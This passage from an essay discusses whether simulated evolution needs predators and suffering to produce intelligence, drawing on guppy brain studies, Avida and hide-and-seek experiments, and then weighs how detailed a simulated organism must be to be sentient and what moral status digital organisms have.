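Selection doesn't require early deaths, and a learning system can work without negative rewards. But on one view, intelligence evolves only where life is hard, so a simulated world without predators, parasites or hunger would never produce anything more than simple animals. If so, anyone who wants simulated evolution to produce intelligence has to accept the suffering too.

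The usual argument for this view concerns arms races, in which each side's improvement selects for improvement in the other. As gazelles get faster, selection favours faster cheetahs, which in turn leads to still faster gazelles. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) attributes the vast complexity of life on Earth to this kind of competition and coevolution.

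A hard life can mean several things. Predators kill and eat animals. Parasites live off a host, often without killing it. Scarcity may mean hunger, or only that a world has room for fewer animals than are born. Members of the same species compete for food, mates and rank, sometimes without anyone getting hurt. In an arms race, a challenge can become harder as the animals get better at it. A challenge can also rise without physical harm, as when a chess player faces a stronger opponent after every win and risks only losing a game.

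### Predators and brain size

The best-known case of danger and complexity rising together is the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. *Raptorial appendages of the Cambrian apex predator Anomalocaris canadensis* (2023) describes a surge in predation at the time. According to the escalation hypothesis, pressure from enemies drove animals to evolve shells, spines and other defences.

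Fossils give this hypothesis some support. *Evolutionary escalation in an exceptionally preserved Cambrian biota from the Grand Canyon* (2025) reports that more advanced animals seem to have appeared in favourable waters and later spread into harsher ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But *Exploring abnormal Cambrian-aged trilobites in the Smithsonian collection* (2020) notes that there is little quantitative evidence. It proposes comparing trilobites of one species from successive layers of rock to see whether their defences changed in response to injuries. *Increased habitat segregation at the dawn of the Phanerozoic* (2023) discusses a model with little competition, in which new species mostly used resources that other species had left unused.

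Even clear evidence of escalation would say little about intelligence. A trilobite with longer spines is safer, but no cleverer.

Evidence about brains is more relevant. *Predation pressure shapes brain anatomy in the wild* (2017) cites fossils suggesting that hoofed mammals evolved larger brains in the presence of carnivores. Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested the idea directly in *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*. They put 800 guppies, bred for large or small brains that differed in size by up to 14%, in each of six artificial streams. After several weeks they added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each.

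Thirteen weeks later, about 50% of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 44% of the small-brained ones. Brain size made no difference to the males' survival, perhaps because large-brained males are also more colourful and easier to spot.

About 2,700 guppies died in those weeks, and small-brained females accounted for only about 80 more of these deaths than large-brained females did. Roughly 3% of the deaths therefore selected for larger brains. Predation may favour intelligence, but it selects for it very inefficiently.

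Reducing predation doesn't reliably shrink brains. Mitchell, Vega-Trejo and Kotrschal (2020), in *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases*, examined guppies descended from fish that researchers had moved from a river with many predators to four streams with fewer. They expected smaller brains after eight or nine years, or about 15 generations. Relative to body size, brains had instead grown by about 12% in two streams. They were 6% larger in the third, which could be due to chance, and hadn't changed in the fourth.

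Mitchell and his co-authors suggest that abundant food in the first years made large brains easier to sustain. They also report that some earlier comparisons of wild fish found larger brains where predators were common, while others found smaller brains or no difference. In *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022) also call the evidence inconclusive.

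Shulman and Bostrom give a reason why a deadly environment might even hold intelligence back. The shorter an animal's expected life, the less time it has to benefit from what it learns. Suppose one kind of animal is born able to find 2 units of food a day. Another finds only 1 unit a day for its first 20 days, while it learns, and 3 units a day after that. If both face a 1% risk of death each day, the learner can expect about 264 units over its life and the other animal 200. At a daily risk of 10%, the learner can expect only about 12 units and the other animal 20. The learner gets more food only if it has a better than even chance of surviving the first 20 days, which requires a daily risk below about 3.4%.

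The result would change if learning also helped the animal escape, as larger brains seem to have helped the female guppies. Predation should therefore favour intelligence where clever prey survive better and live long enough to use what they learn. Where most animals die young whatever they do, fast breeding is probably a better strategy.

### Food, company and the human brain

Some researchers think the hardest problems intelligent animals face come from one another. According to the social-brain hypothesis, large brains evolved for forming alliances, manipulating rivals and avoiding manipulation, which would make their evolution an arms race within a species.

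Comparisons between species give mixed support. In *Why big brains?* (2021), Chambers, Heldstab and colleagues found that brain size in primates was consistently associated with ecological factors, especially diet, with some evidence of a link to social life as well. In carnivores, the most notable factor was home range size. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) used the distance primates travel each day as a measure of how hard it is to find food, and population density as a measure of social complexity. Distance had a clear effect on the whole brain and on both regions. Density mattered about as much as distance for one region, but had a much weaker effect on the whole brain and no significant effect on the other region.

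None of this establishes what caused what. Large groups may favour large brains, or large brains may make large groups possible.

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, tried to overcome this problem with a mathematical model. In the model, a female divides her energy at each age among her brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. She may do this alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or with a partner against another pair.

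González-Forero and Gardner took the energy costs of brains and bodies mainly from published measurements of people. They then let the pattern of growth evolve under different mixtures of the four challenges to find which one produced adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best match was 60% ecological challenges, 30% cooperation against nature, 10% competition between groups and no competition between individuals.

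These percentages describe how often each challenge occurs, not how much of human brain size each one explains. In the best-fitting account of human evolution, ecological challenges made brains larger and social challenges made them smaller. Cooperation reduced brain size because individuals could rely on a partner's skills. Competition between individuals either reduced brain size or produced larger brains in bodies much smaller than ours.

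In the model, competition between groups could start an arms race if there was also a lot of cooperation, but brain size then rose and fell in cycles or collapsed instead of staying large. Clever rivals made energy so hard to obtain that individuals did better by reproducing early than by using it to grow a large brain. McElreath (2018), in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, explains that competition and ecological challenges have different effects because rivals can match an individual's gains in skill, while an ecological challenge in the model stays the same.

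McElreath also points out that the model covers only humans, leaves out cultural dynamics, and is sensitive to details such as how skill affects reproduction. Leaving out culture may be a serious omission, since *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) presents a different model in which culture and learning drive the growth of brains.

Later work on the original model has changed how its results are interpreted. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage, but found that large brains were a by-product of selection on fertility and weren't directly favoured. The genetic link between the two depended on a challenging ecology and, it seems, on culture that builds up over generations. The model's histories aren't always realistic. In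 *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025), the simulated brains of *Homo habilis* swing between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling down.

In González-Forero and Gómez-Robles's model, unskilled individuals have fewer offspring, but everyone has the same constant chance of survival. The model therefore can't show whether predators or famines mattered in human evolution, though it does show that human-sized brains could in principle evolve even if unskilled individuals didn't die sooner.

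### Parasites and predators in Avida

Researchers can't repeat human evolution with and without predators, but they can run that experiment on the self-copying programs in Avida. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014), programs obtained resources by performing any of nine logic functions, and harder functions earned no more than easier ones. But a parasite could infect any host that shared at least one of its functions, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

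Every population started with programs that could perform only NOT, one of the two simplest functions. The table shows how complex the hosts' functions became under different conditions.

| Parasites | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| None | Low, and no population out of 50 evolved EQU, the hardest function |
| Evolving alongside the hosts | Highest, and 17 of 50 populations evolved EQU |
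| Evolving alongside the hosts, then removed halfway through | Higher than with no parasites, but lower than with parasites throughout |
| A fixed mixture saved from an earlier run | Higher than with no parasites, but lower than with evolving ones |
| A changing mixture copied from an earlier run | Higher than with no parasites, but lower than with evolving ones |
| One parasite type against one host type at a time | About the same as with no parasites |

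A host could escape infection by switching to a function that nearby parasites couldn't perform. Many parasites evolved to perform four or five functions each, so the easy functions remained dangerous and the hosts moved on to harder ones. If the parasites had lost their old functions, the hosts could have gone back and forth between two easy ones. This also explains the last row, where no varied population of parasites kept the old functions unsafe.

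The saved mixtures were varied, but they didn't respond to what the hosts were doing. (In the run with a changing mixture, the hosts often drove the parasites extinct, which must also have reduced the pressure on the hosts.) So the hosts gained most from opponents that were both varied and able to adapt.

In the earlier experiment by Lenski and colleagues, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU without parasites, because harder functions earned larger rewards. The two experiments differed in population size and length, and the gap between 23 and the 17 that evolved it with parasites could easily be due to chance. Still, graded rewards worked about as well as parasites. The advantage of using parasites was that the experimenters didn't have to decide in advance how much each function was worth.

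The Avida result is compatible with Shulman and Bostrom's view that contests between parasites and immune systems are irrelevant to intelligence. Zaman and colleagues measured complexity by the functions a host computed, and they designed their parasites to enter through those same functions, so a host could escape only by computing something different. By contrast, an animal can resist malaria through a change in its blood cells without becoming any more intelligent.

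*Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) used a version of Avida in which organisms could evolve to eat one another. Prey moved around a grid of about 63,000 cells and needed ten units of food to reproduce. A predator gained a tenth of what its victim had eaten. Thirty populations evolved with predators and thirty without, for about 19,500 generations of prey.

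By the end, 9.4% of the actions of prey that had evolved with predators depended on information from their senses, compared with 5.0% for prey that had evolved without them. Scattering fixed barriers around the world had no detectable effect. Prey that had evolved with predators also used their senses more to find food. Their fitness fell by almost 10% if they couldn't detect food, while the other prey did about as well as before. When the two groups competed in a world without predators, the median population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests.

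Wagner and colleagues describe this as a "strategy chase" rather than a pure arms race. The prey kept changing how they moved and turned, and many of the new patterns were no more complex than the ones before. The attack rate fell by about a third over the experiment, and it kept falling even when the prey's use of their senses hardly changed.

The experiment shows that evolving predators can improve prey in ways that fixed walls don't, but not whether the improvement came from the danger or from having an opponent that kept changing. Organisms also died in the populations without predators. Whenever a birth took one of these populations above 700 organisms, the program deleted another organism at random, and it also deleted any organism older than 500 updates. Predators mainly made death depend more on what the prey did.

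### Opponents that don't kill

In the hide-and-seek experiment by Baker and colleagues, agents competed but did not kill each other. Two teams of one to three agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. On each step after an initial preparation period, the hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no reward for touching the objects, and they learned by gradient training, not evolution.

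At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were moving the ramps out of reach and locking them before building. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter, which the simulated physics happened to allow. The hiders responded by locking every box first.

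Losing earned a reward of −1 and winning earned +1. Because every game lasted 240 steps, rewards of 0 and 2 would have worked as well, so the same arms race could in principle have happened without a negative reward for being caught. Whether such agents could suffer under either version is a separate question.

The hide-and-seek agents' skills were fairly narrow. Baker and colleagues gave them five new tasks, including remembering a starting position and placing boxes on marked sites. Practice at hide-and-seek helped slightly on three tasks. The agents were slightly worse at counting hidden boxes than agents trained to explore, and they learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than untrained agents. The researchers also think this game is unlikely to produce further strategies.

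More recent work uses language models to write the competing programs. Foundation Model Self-Play, a 2025 system, did this for games such as pursuit and evasion. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. A language model wrote and altered the warriors, and an evolutionary search kept the better versions.

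Warriors that evolved against a single opponent were specialists. There were 294 opponents written by people, and for 96% of them, at least one evolved warrior could win or draw. But the average warrior could do so against only 28% of them. Kumar and his co-authors then evolved warriors in rounds, with each new one facing the winners of the earlier rounds. Across 96 series of rounds, the warriors gradually became better at beating programs they had never met. One beat 80% of a collection written by people. (Later warriors also had more rounds of search behind them, so the changing opponents may not deserve all the credit.)

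When each new warrior faced only the latest winner, the series often cycled, as in rock-paper-scissors. Having it face the winners of ten rounds reduced these cycles by 77%. Old opponents remained a threat, much as the parasites with several functions did in Avida. But the old warriors were saved files, which the program could run any number of times and which didn't have to win again to be kept.

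### Rising challenges without an enemy

Other methods do without combat. One is novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced and which solved the maze with dead ends described earlier. A program describes each individual's behaviour with a few numbers, such as the place where a robot finished in a maze, and finds the k most similar earlier results. If these lie at distances d₁ to d_k from the new one, then

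**novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k**

If k is 3, a robot that finishes 1, 2 and 3 metres from where its nearest predecessors finished scores 2, the average of those distances. One that finishes 8, 9 and 10 metres away scores 9, even if it went in the wrong direction. Once a population has tried the simple behaviours, anything new will tend to be more complicated.

The weakness of novelty search is that most new behaviour is useless. Baker and colleagues had this problem when they compared hide-and-seek with a related method that rewards agents for reaching situations they have rarely been in. When only the positions of boxes counted towards novelty, the agents learned to move boxes around. When rotation, speed and other details also counted, the agents moved the boxes much less, because there were easier ways to do something new. A person had to choose which differences to count, but in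 hide-and-seek some differences matter automatically because they help an agent beat its opponent.

Minimal criterion coevolution, which Jonathan Brant and Stanley proposed in 2017, avoids part of this problem by evolving mazes together with the robots that solve them. A robot can reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze can reproduce if at least one robot solves it. Mazes can become more complicated, but a maze that no robot solves can't reproduce, so neither side gains by making the other fail completely. POET's limits on the difficulty of new obstacle courses serve a similar purpose.

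A person can also set the sequence of tasks, as Lenski and colleagues effectively did with their graded rewards, but it is hard to choose tasks that build general ability. The Core War specialists show that a population can become very good at one test without becoming good at much else, so the tasks would need to be varied as well as increasingly difficult. Unsuccessful individuals still leave no copies under any of these methods, but nothing needs to hunt them.

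### What other organisms contribute

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general reason to expect opponents to help intelligence evolve. He argued on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that almost all the complexity in an animal's environment comes from other organisms. A programmer simulating evolution doesn't have to design this complexity, because it arises when the evolving agents interact. The physical world is complicated too, but Christiano thinks human intelligence doesn't depend on most of its details. He expects that agents given arbitrary rules for how materials break, instead of the real ones, would develop about as well until they started building technology.

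The experiments fit this fairly well. Hide-and-seek produced six stages of strategy with only a few boxes and ramps, and fixed barriers did not improve the prey in Avida. González-Forero and Gardner's model of the human brain gives the main role to ecological challenges, which seems to point the other way, but much of what they call nature consists of other organisms, such as animals that run away and plants with shells or poisons. The model treats these organisms as fixed, although real prey and plants evolve.

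If Christiano is right, a simulation that produces intelligence probably needs many agents that affect one another. They don't all have to be enemies, since animals also create problems for one another by choosing mates, forming alliances, copying discoveries and hiding food. In the Avida and Core War experiments, pressure from opponents that changed and were hard to avoid helped most. That pressure can come from death, starvation or injury, but it can also come from losing games, processor time or chances to reproduce.

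A direct test would be to rerun the predator experiment in Avida, but let captured organisms live out their normal lifespan without having any more offspring. The predator would receive the same amount of food as before. Capture would then have almost the same effect as killing on which genes spread, so there is little reason to expect the prey to evolve less intelligent behaviour. The captured organisms would go on eating, which might make food scarcer, but the programmer could add more.

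The result is harder to predict for animals that learn during their lives. A fish that feels nothing when a predator catches it may have no reason to avoid the next one, so it would need some other signal that it had done badly. Computer experiments can't yet show how unpleasant such a signal has to be. They have produced shelters, better evasion and a difficult logic function, but nothing with the general intelligence of a crow.

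## How detailed a simulated organism must be to be sentient

A simulated organism can receive a signal that something has gone badly without feeling pain. Whether it feels pain may depend on the simulation's level of detail, or how finely it represents the organism. Some simulations reduce an animal to a single number, while others could in principle track its molecules. On many theories of consciousness, the level of detail largely determines p, the chance that a simulated organism is sentient.

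### A ladder of detail

Suppose a kingfisher catches a zebrafish, beats it against a branch and swallows it. A program could represent this in at least five ways.

The crudest program contains no individual fish, only an equation for the population:

**daily change in fish = births − a × fish × kingfishers**

Here *a* measures how good kingfishers are at catching fish. If there are 10,000 fish and 20 kingfishers, and *a* is 0.0005, the birds eat 100 fish a day. The program subtracts 100 from the number of fish without simulating the death of any particular fish.

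On the second rung, each fish is a token with a few stored values, such as its position, age and energy. One rule moves the token away from any kingfisher within two metres, and another deletes it in three out of ten kingfisher strikes. The program now has individuals that flee and die, but they have no brains. A programmer could add a value called "pain" and set it to 10 whenever a bird strikes, but giving the value that name would not make the fish any more likely to feel pain.

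At the third level of detail, each fish has a small neural network that receives sensory input and learns from rewards. The network might receive a coarse image of the water's surface and control the tail. If a bird grabs the fish and drops it, the program sends a reward of −10 and adjusts the network's weights, so the fish dives sooner when the next shadow passes. The program still leaves out pain nerves, stress hormones and nearly all of a real fish's brain.

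The fourth rung is a model of the whole nervous system, which in an adult zebrafish has about 10 million neurons. The model includes the nerve endings that respond to the beak and the burst of activity that makes the fish struggle. It may leave out much of the chemistry that changes how neurons behave, including the opioids that dull pain.

A molecular simulation, the fifth rung, would add the opioids binding to their receptors and the oxygen running out in the gills. It would omit very little that biologists know about, but no existing computer could run it for a whole fish.

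Real models are hard to rank on a single scale of detail. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) rated brain models separately on features such as wiring, learning and chemical signalling, and no model scored highly on all of them. A program could also simulate every molecule in a fish's gut while controlling the fish's behaviour with rules as simple as a token's. Detail in the gut would presumably matter much less for sentience than detail in the brain.

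### What the main theories imply

According to functionalism, a state is pain because of what it does, such as responding to injury and making an animal protect the wound. The material that produces the state doesn't matter, so a program could be in pain if its states played the right roles.

Two more specific theories are usually understood in the same way. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when one part of the mind broadcasts it to many others, such as memory, planning and movement. Higher-order theories hold that a state is conscious only if the animal also represents itself as being in that state, so to feel pain consciously, a fish would need some awareness of its pain as well as the pain signal.

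| What represents the fish | Functionalism | Global workspace theory | Higher-order theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number in an equation | Not sentient | Not sentient | Not sentient |
| A token that follows rules | Almost certainly not sentient | Not sentient | Not sentient |
| A small network with senses and rewards | Perhaps sentient, if a few simple roles are enough | Sentient only if the network has a workspace | Sentient only if the network represents its own states |
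| A whole nervous system | Probably sentient if real fish are | Sentient if real fish have a workspace and the model reproduces it | Sentient if real fish represent their own states, which is doubtful |
| Every molecule | Sentient if real fish are | Same as above | Same as above |

The theory in the third row is the most problematic. It doesn't say how large or capable a workspace has to be, so a short program in which five modules compete to broadcast a message to the others might meet its requirements, though few people would call that program conscious. The theory also explains consciousness in general, so a program that met its requirements would still need valence to be sentient.

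Functionalists also disagree about how much of an animal a program has to copy to be sentient. Some think it only has to match the animal's responses to every situation. Others think it must also match the animal's internal organisation, though not necessarily neuron by neuron.

Under integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, adding detail to a simulated organism makes little difference to whether an ordinary computer running it is conscious. The theory identifies consciousness with how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole, beyond what they would do separately. Simulated neurons in an ordinary computer don't physically affect one another. They are numbers in memory, and a processor fetches a few at a time, does arithmetic on them and writes back the results. Defenders of the theory conclude that such a computer has hardly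 any consciousness, whether it is running a population equation or simulating 10 million neurons.

On this theory, consciousness depends on the hardware, not the software it runs. A chip whose circuits physically influenced one another as a fish's neurons do might be conscious. A civilization that switched to such chips to save energy could therefore create suffering without changing its simulations.

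The neuroscientist Anil Seth also doubts that software is enough. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and Seth thinks consciousness is closely tied to this task, perhaps down to the metabolism of individual cells. A simulated fish has no real metabolism, so if Seth is right, even a molecular simulation would probably feel nothing, though an artificial organism made from real chemistry might feel something. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely on current trends, but more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

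### Simulated storms and simulated sums

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known objection to the idea of sentient programs. In *Can computers think*, he argues against the view that the mind is just a computer program. If that view were right, even a computer built from old beer cans and powered by windmills could have a mind. Searle points out that nobody expects a simulated storm to make us wet. By the same reasoning, we should not expect a simulated injury to hurt.

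Functionalists reply that simulating something sometimes produces a real instance of it. A simulated storm isn't wet, because it contains no water. But a simulated pocket calculator that adds 7 and 5 gets 12, and a simulated game of chess is still a game of chess, because sums and chess games consist of patterns of steps that can occur in any suitable material. If pain is also such a pattern, a simulated fish can really have it.

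This reply can seem to assume what it sets out to prove. In an exchange on the blog Conscious Entities (2014), one participant denied this, saying that the argument's conclusion, not its premise, is that consciousness is independent of physical material. But defenders of the argument still need a reason to think that pain is more like addition, which a computer really performs when it simulates it, than like a storm, which a computer only represents.

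David Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment in which the neurons of a fish in pain are replaced one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The fish would struggle just as hard throughout, and it is hard to believe that its pain would gradually fade or vanish when one particular chip went in. Anil Seth objects that chips couldn't do everything living neurons do, so a perfect replacement may be impossible. The thought experiment makes functionalism more plausible, but it doesn't rule out biological views. If pain depends on biology, as those views hold, a simulated organism won't feel it however detailed the simulation is.

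### Worms, flies and larger brains

Zanichelli and colleagues use "simulation" in a narrow sense, for a model that matches an animal's outputs. They call a model an emulation if it matches those outputs because the same processes occur in it as in the animal. Most whole-animal models are somewhere between the two.

Biologists published the connectome, or wiring diagram, of the nematode *C. elegans* in 1986. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of the worm, includes 136 of its roughly 300 neurons. It divides each neuron into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, models 14 types of ion channel, and connects the network to a body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm zigzags towards a chemical, as real worms do, but BAAIWorm doesn't reproduce their other behaviour.

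A complete wiring diagram isn't enough to emulate even a worm. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, chemical signals that can spread beyond the connections between neurons, but no worm simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' survey includes them. When researchers measured how activity spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in real worms, the results often differed from what the wiring predicted because of signals outside those connections.

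Zebrafish larvae have around 100,000 neurons and can learn to avoid places where they have had electric shocks. Their best embodied model, simZFish, simulates groups of similar neurons rather than individual ones, and gives each group a single average firing rate. The model has two cameras for eyes and a body in seven segments. Both the simulated fish and a robot that uses the same model can hold their position in moving water by sight alone.

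Fruit-fly models are more complete. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections in a simulated body. The fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. The model includes a visual system, but it hardly affects what the fly does. A separate controller, trained on recordings of real flies, moves the legs. The brain steers this controller through only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands to a real fly's body.

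Eon Systems acknowledges that its model largely lacks hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger, so it can detect sugar without being hungry. The neuroscientist Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that the underlying brain model gives every neuron the same properties. It sets the strength of each connection by multiplying the number of contacts between the two neurons by a single constant, which the researchers chose by trial and error.

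In September 2026, the release of a connectome of the complete male fly nervous system set off a craze for virtual flies that played video games or traded cryptocurrency. One Reddit user worried that people were torturing them. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains aren't conscious and that most of the demonstrations he could check did not run a full loop from the senses to movement.

Newer research connects more of the nervous system to the body. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) describes a virtual fruit fly model, presented in November, that links neurons to all 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When the researchers prompted the virtual fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that in living flies making similar turns. Activating these neurons while the fly walked forward also made it turn.

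Realistic movement by itself is poor evidence that a model works like an animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, and the resulting creature walked very much like a fly. We can learn nothing about either animal from this result, because the trained network could produce good walking even from the wrong brain.

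Larger brain models are less connected to behaviour. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model of the whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections, that ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that simulations the size of a monkey's brain now appear technically feasible, but that a model of this kind isn't necessarily complete or accurate.

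| Model | Neurons in the model | Neurons in the animal | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | 136 | About 300 | Zigzags towards a chemical |
| simZFish | Units that stand for groups of neurons | About 100,000 in a larva | Holds its position in moving water |
| Eon Systems' fly | About 140,000 | About 166,000, including the nerve cord | Finds food, cleans its antennae and eats |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Almost 10 million | About 70 million in the whole brain | None, since it has no body |

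The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports scientists' estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish could be three to eight years away, and a human one a few decades. Stanford has started a five-year effort to collect data for a "digital twin" of the human brain, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about its feasibility and usefulness. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. Emulations of small animals are therefore likely to reach the fourth rung first.

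### Sandberg's principle

Researchers may have to decide how to treat an emulated fish before anyone knows which theory of consciousness is right. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original, and treating it accordingly. Under this proposal, researchers shouldn't do an experiment on an emulated mouse if it would be too painful to do on a real one.

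Suppose there is an 80% chance that zebrafish are sentient, and a 50% chance that an accurate program would preserve whatever makes them so. The chance that an emulated zebrafish is sentient is then 40%. Under Sandberg's principle, researchers would act as if the second figure were 100%, giving the emulation the same protection as a real fish without claiming that it is sentient. They might therefore give up useful experiments on programs that feel nothing. Sandberg (2015) notes in *How much should we care for virtual mice?* that such programs could replace many experiments on real animals.

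The principle also works less well when the copy is flawed, because a flawed copy could be worse off than its original. The body's own opioids, which dull pain in frightened rats, are neuropeptides, so a model with working pain circuits but no neuropeptides would lack that relief. An emulated zebrafish in a kingfisher's beak might then feel more pain than a real one. If so, treating it like a real fish would not be cautious enough.

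### Accuracy against safety

The research group with ten thousand planets could try to avoid these problems by using tokens instead of brains. Suppose it gives each token a value for brain size, and assumes that a slightly larger brain reduces an animal's offspring by 2% because it needs more food, but increases them by 3% because it helps the animal escape predators. Large brains will spread, but they wouldn't if the group had set the benefit at 1%. The simulation's result for how often intelligence evolves therefore mostly reflects the programmers' guess about how useful intelligence is.

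The group can avoid guessing only by letting the simulated animals use their brains and seeing which animals survive. Functionalists associate sentience with some of the abilities that make a brain useful, such as remembering a danger, weighing it against hunger and learning from an injury, so a simulation detailed enough to predict how minds evolve may contain some.

A program might be able to predict what animals do without reproducing how they do it. One program learned from two hours of recordings of about 70,000 neurons in a zebrafish larva, and can predict the brain's next activity without modelling a body or senses. Its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. Zanichelli and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, comparing a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The language model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked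 about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make something up. A program trained on recordings of animals might have the same problem in simulated evolution, which keeps producing new animals that nobody has recorded and putting them in new situations.

The conflict disappears if accurate prediction takes less detail than sentience does. If Seth or the defenders of integrated information theory are right, every simulation on an ordinary computer is probably safe, however accurate it is. If functionalism is right, the range of detail that allows accurate prediction without sentience could be narrow or might not exist. Greater computing power could make the conflict worse. Arbital argues that with unlimited computing power, the most accurate models of people would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them. The same would presumably apply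 to models of fish.

### Detail that varies

A program can represent an animal in more detail at some times than at others. Video games already draw nearby trees in more detail than distant ones. A simulation of evolution could treat a zebrafish as a token while it swims in open water, then switch to a full model of its brain when a kingfisher appears, because that is when small differences between brains affect survival.

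Suppose a fish spends 1% of its life near predators, with a welfare of −10 at those times and +1 otherwise. If the program simulated its whole life in detail, its average welfare would be 0.99 − 0.10 = +0.89. If the program simulated only the dangerous 1% in detail, it would use nearly 99% less computing and remove all of the fish's pleasure, but the fish would suffer just as much. Varying the detail reduces suffering only if the program skips the bad moments, which are often the ones that decide which animals reproduce.

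### Creatures that copy no known animal

Most animals on the ten thousand planets would have no counterpart on Earth, so Sandberg's principle couldn't be applied to them directly. They also couldn't be missing detail in the way a copy can. A thousand simple units make a very crude model of a zebrafish, but if a creature evolved with a thousand simple units, they are its entire brain and not a model of anything. It has no original whose opioids could be left out, though evolution might have given it something with the same effect.

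Witkowski and Schwitzgebel point out that a mind with unfamiliar kinds of memory and representation could still have features that might be sufficient for consciousness, such as a global workspace. Researchers would have to look for these features without a familiar brain to guide them. Behaviour might be better evidence for evolved creatures than it was for the digital sphinx, which learned to walk by imitating flies. If evolved creatures rested injured limbs and gave up food to avoid further injury, they couldn't be imitating animals they had never encountered. However, selection could produce such behaviour through simple reflexes.

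The creatures can also become more complex while the program's level of detail stays the same. A method like NEAT could start with ten simple units and eventually produce ten million equally simple ones. A group that checked only the first generation could easily miss the change. If social simulations with conscious minds become feasible, Saad gives a 40% chance that people will unwittingly run large numbers of them.

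Checking later generations is also difficult because, as one commenter on Arbital's page noted, a test that runs a program to find out whether it contains a mind may create one before the test produces a result.

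## The moral status of digital organisms that exist now

Researchers have been creating and deleting simple digital organisms since the early 1990s, although nobody has yet emulated a whole zebrafish. In 2003, Thiel, Bergmann and Grey complained in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* that nobody was studying the ethical questions this raised. They asked whether people should create beings that can suffer and place them in worlds where some suffering is inevitable. They also pointed out that researchers accept strict limits on what they do to mice but don't worry about the welfare of bacteria; today's digital organisms could resemble either.

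### Signs to look for

In 2023, the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long and their colleagues proposed assessing AI systems by how they work inside, and they set out the method more formally in 2025. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that they took 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems for them. A system with more of the indicators is a better candidate for consciousness. The researchers concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

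One indicator is agency, which means learning from feedback to pursue goals, especially when the system must weigh competing ones. Another is embodiment, which means modeling how one's movements change what one senses. The body can be virtual.

The method assumes functionalism, as *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) points out. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* challenges that assumption by appealing to the view that consciousness is biological, and questions whether anyone can judge that a particular AI is conscious. If the biological view is right, none of the organisms in this section feel anything, because they all run on ordinary chips.

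Most of the 14 indicators concern consciousness in general. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (Campero, 2024) lists 13 more for pain and pleasure. One comes from a theory that pain is an internal signal the mind learns from, and another from a theory that separates a "liking" part, which judges how good things are, from a "wanting" part, which chooses actions. Campero also notes that pain makes animals want to end the experience itself, not only the injury. For example, injured fish prefer places where a local anaesthetic is available.

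Four questions cover most of what matters in judging whether a digital organism has moral status. Does it have a signal that works like valence? Does it learn during its life? Does it have a single model of itself and its surroundings? Can it trade off one need against another as circumstances change?

### Four kinds of organism

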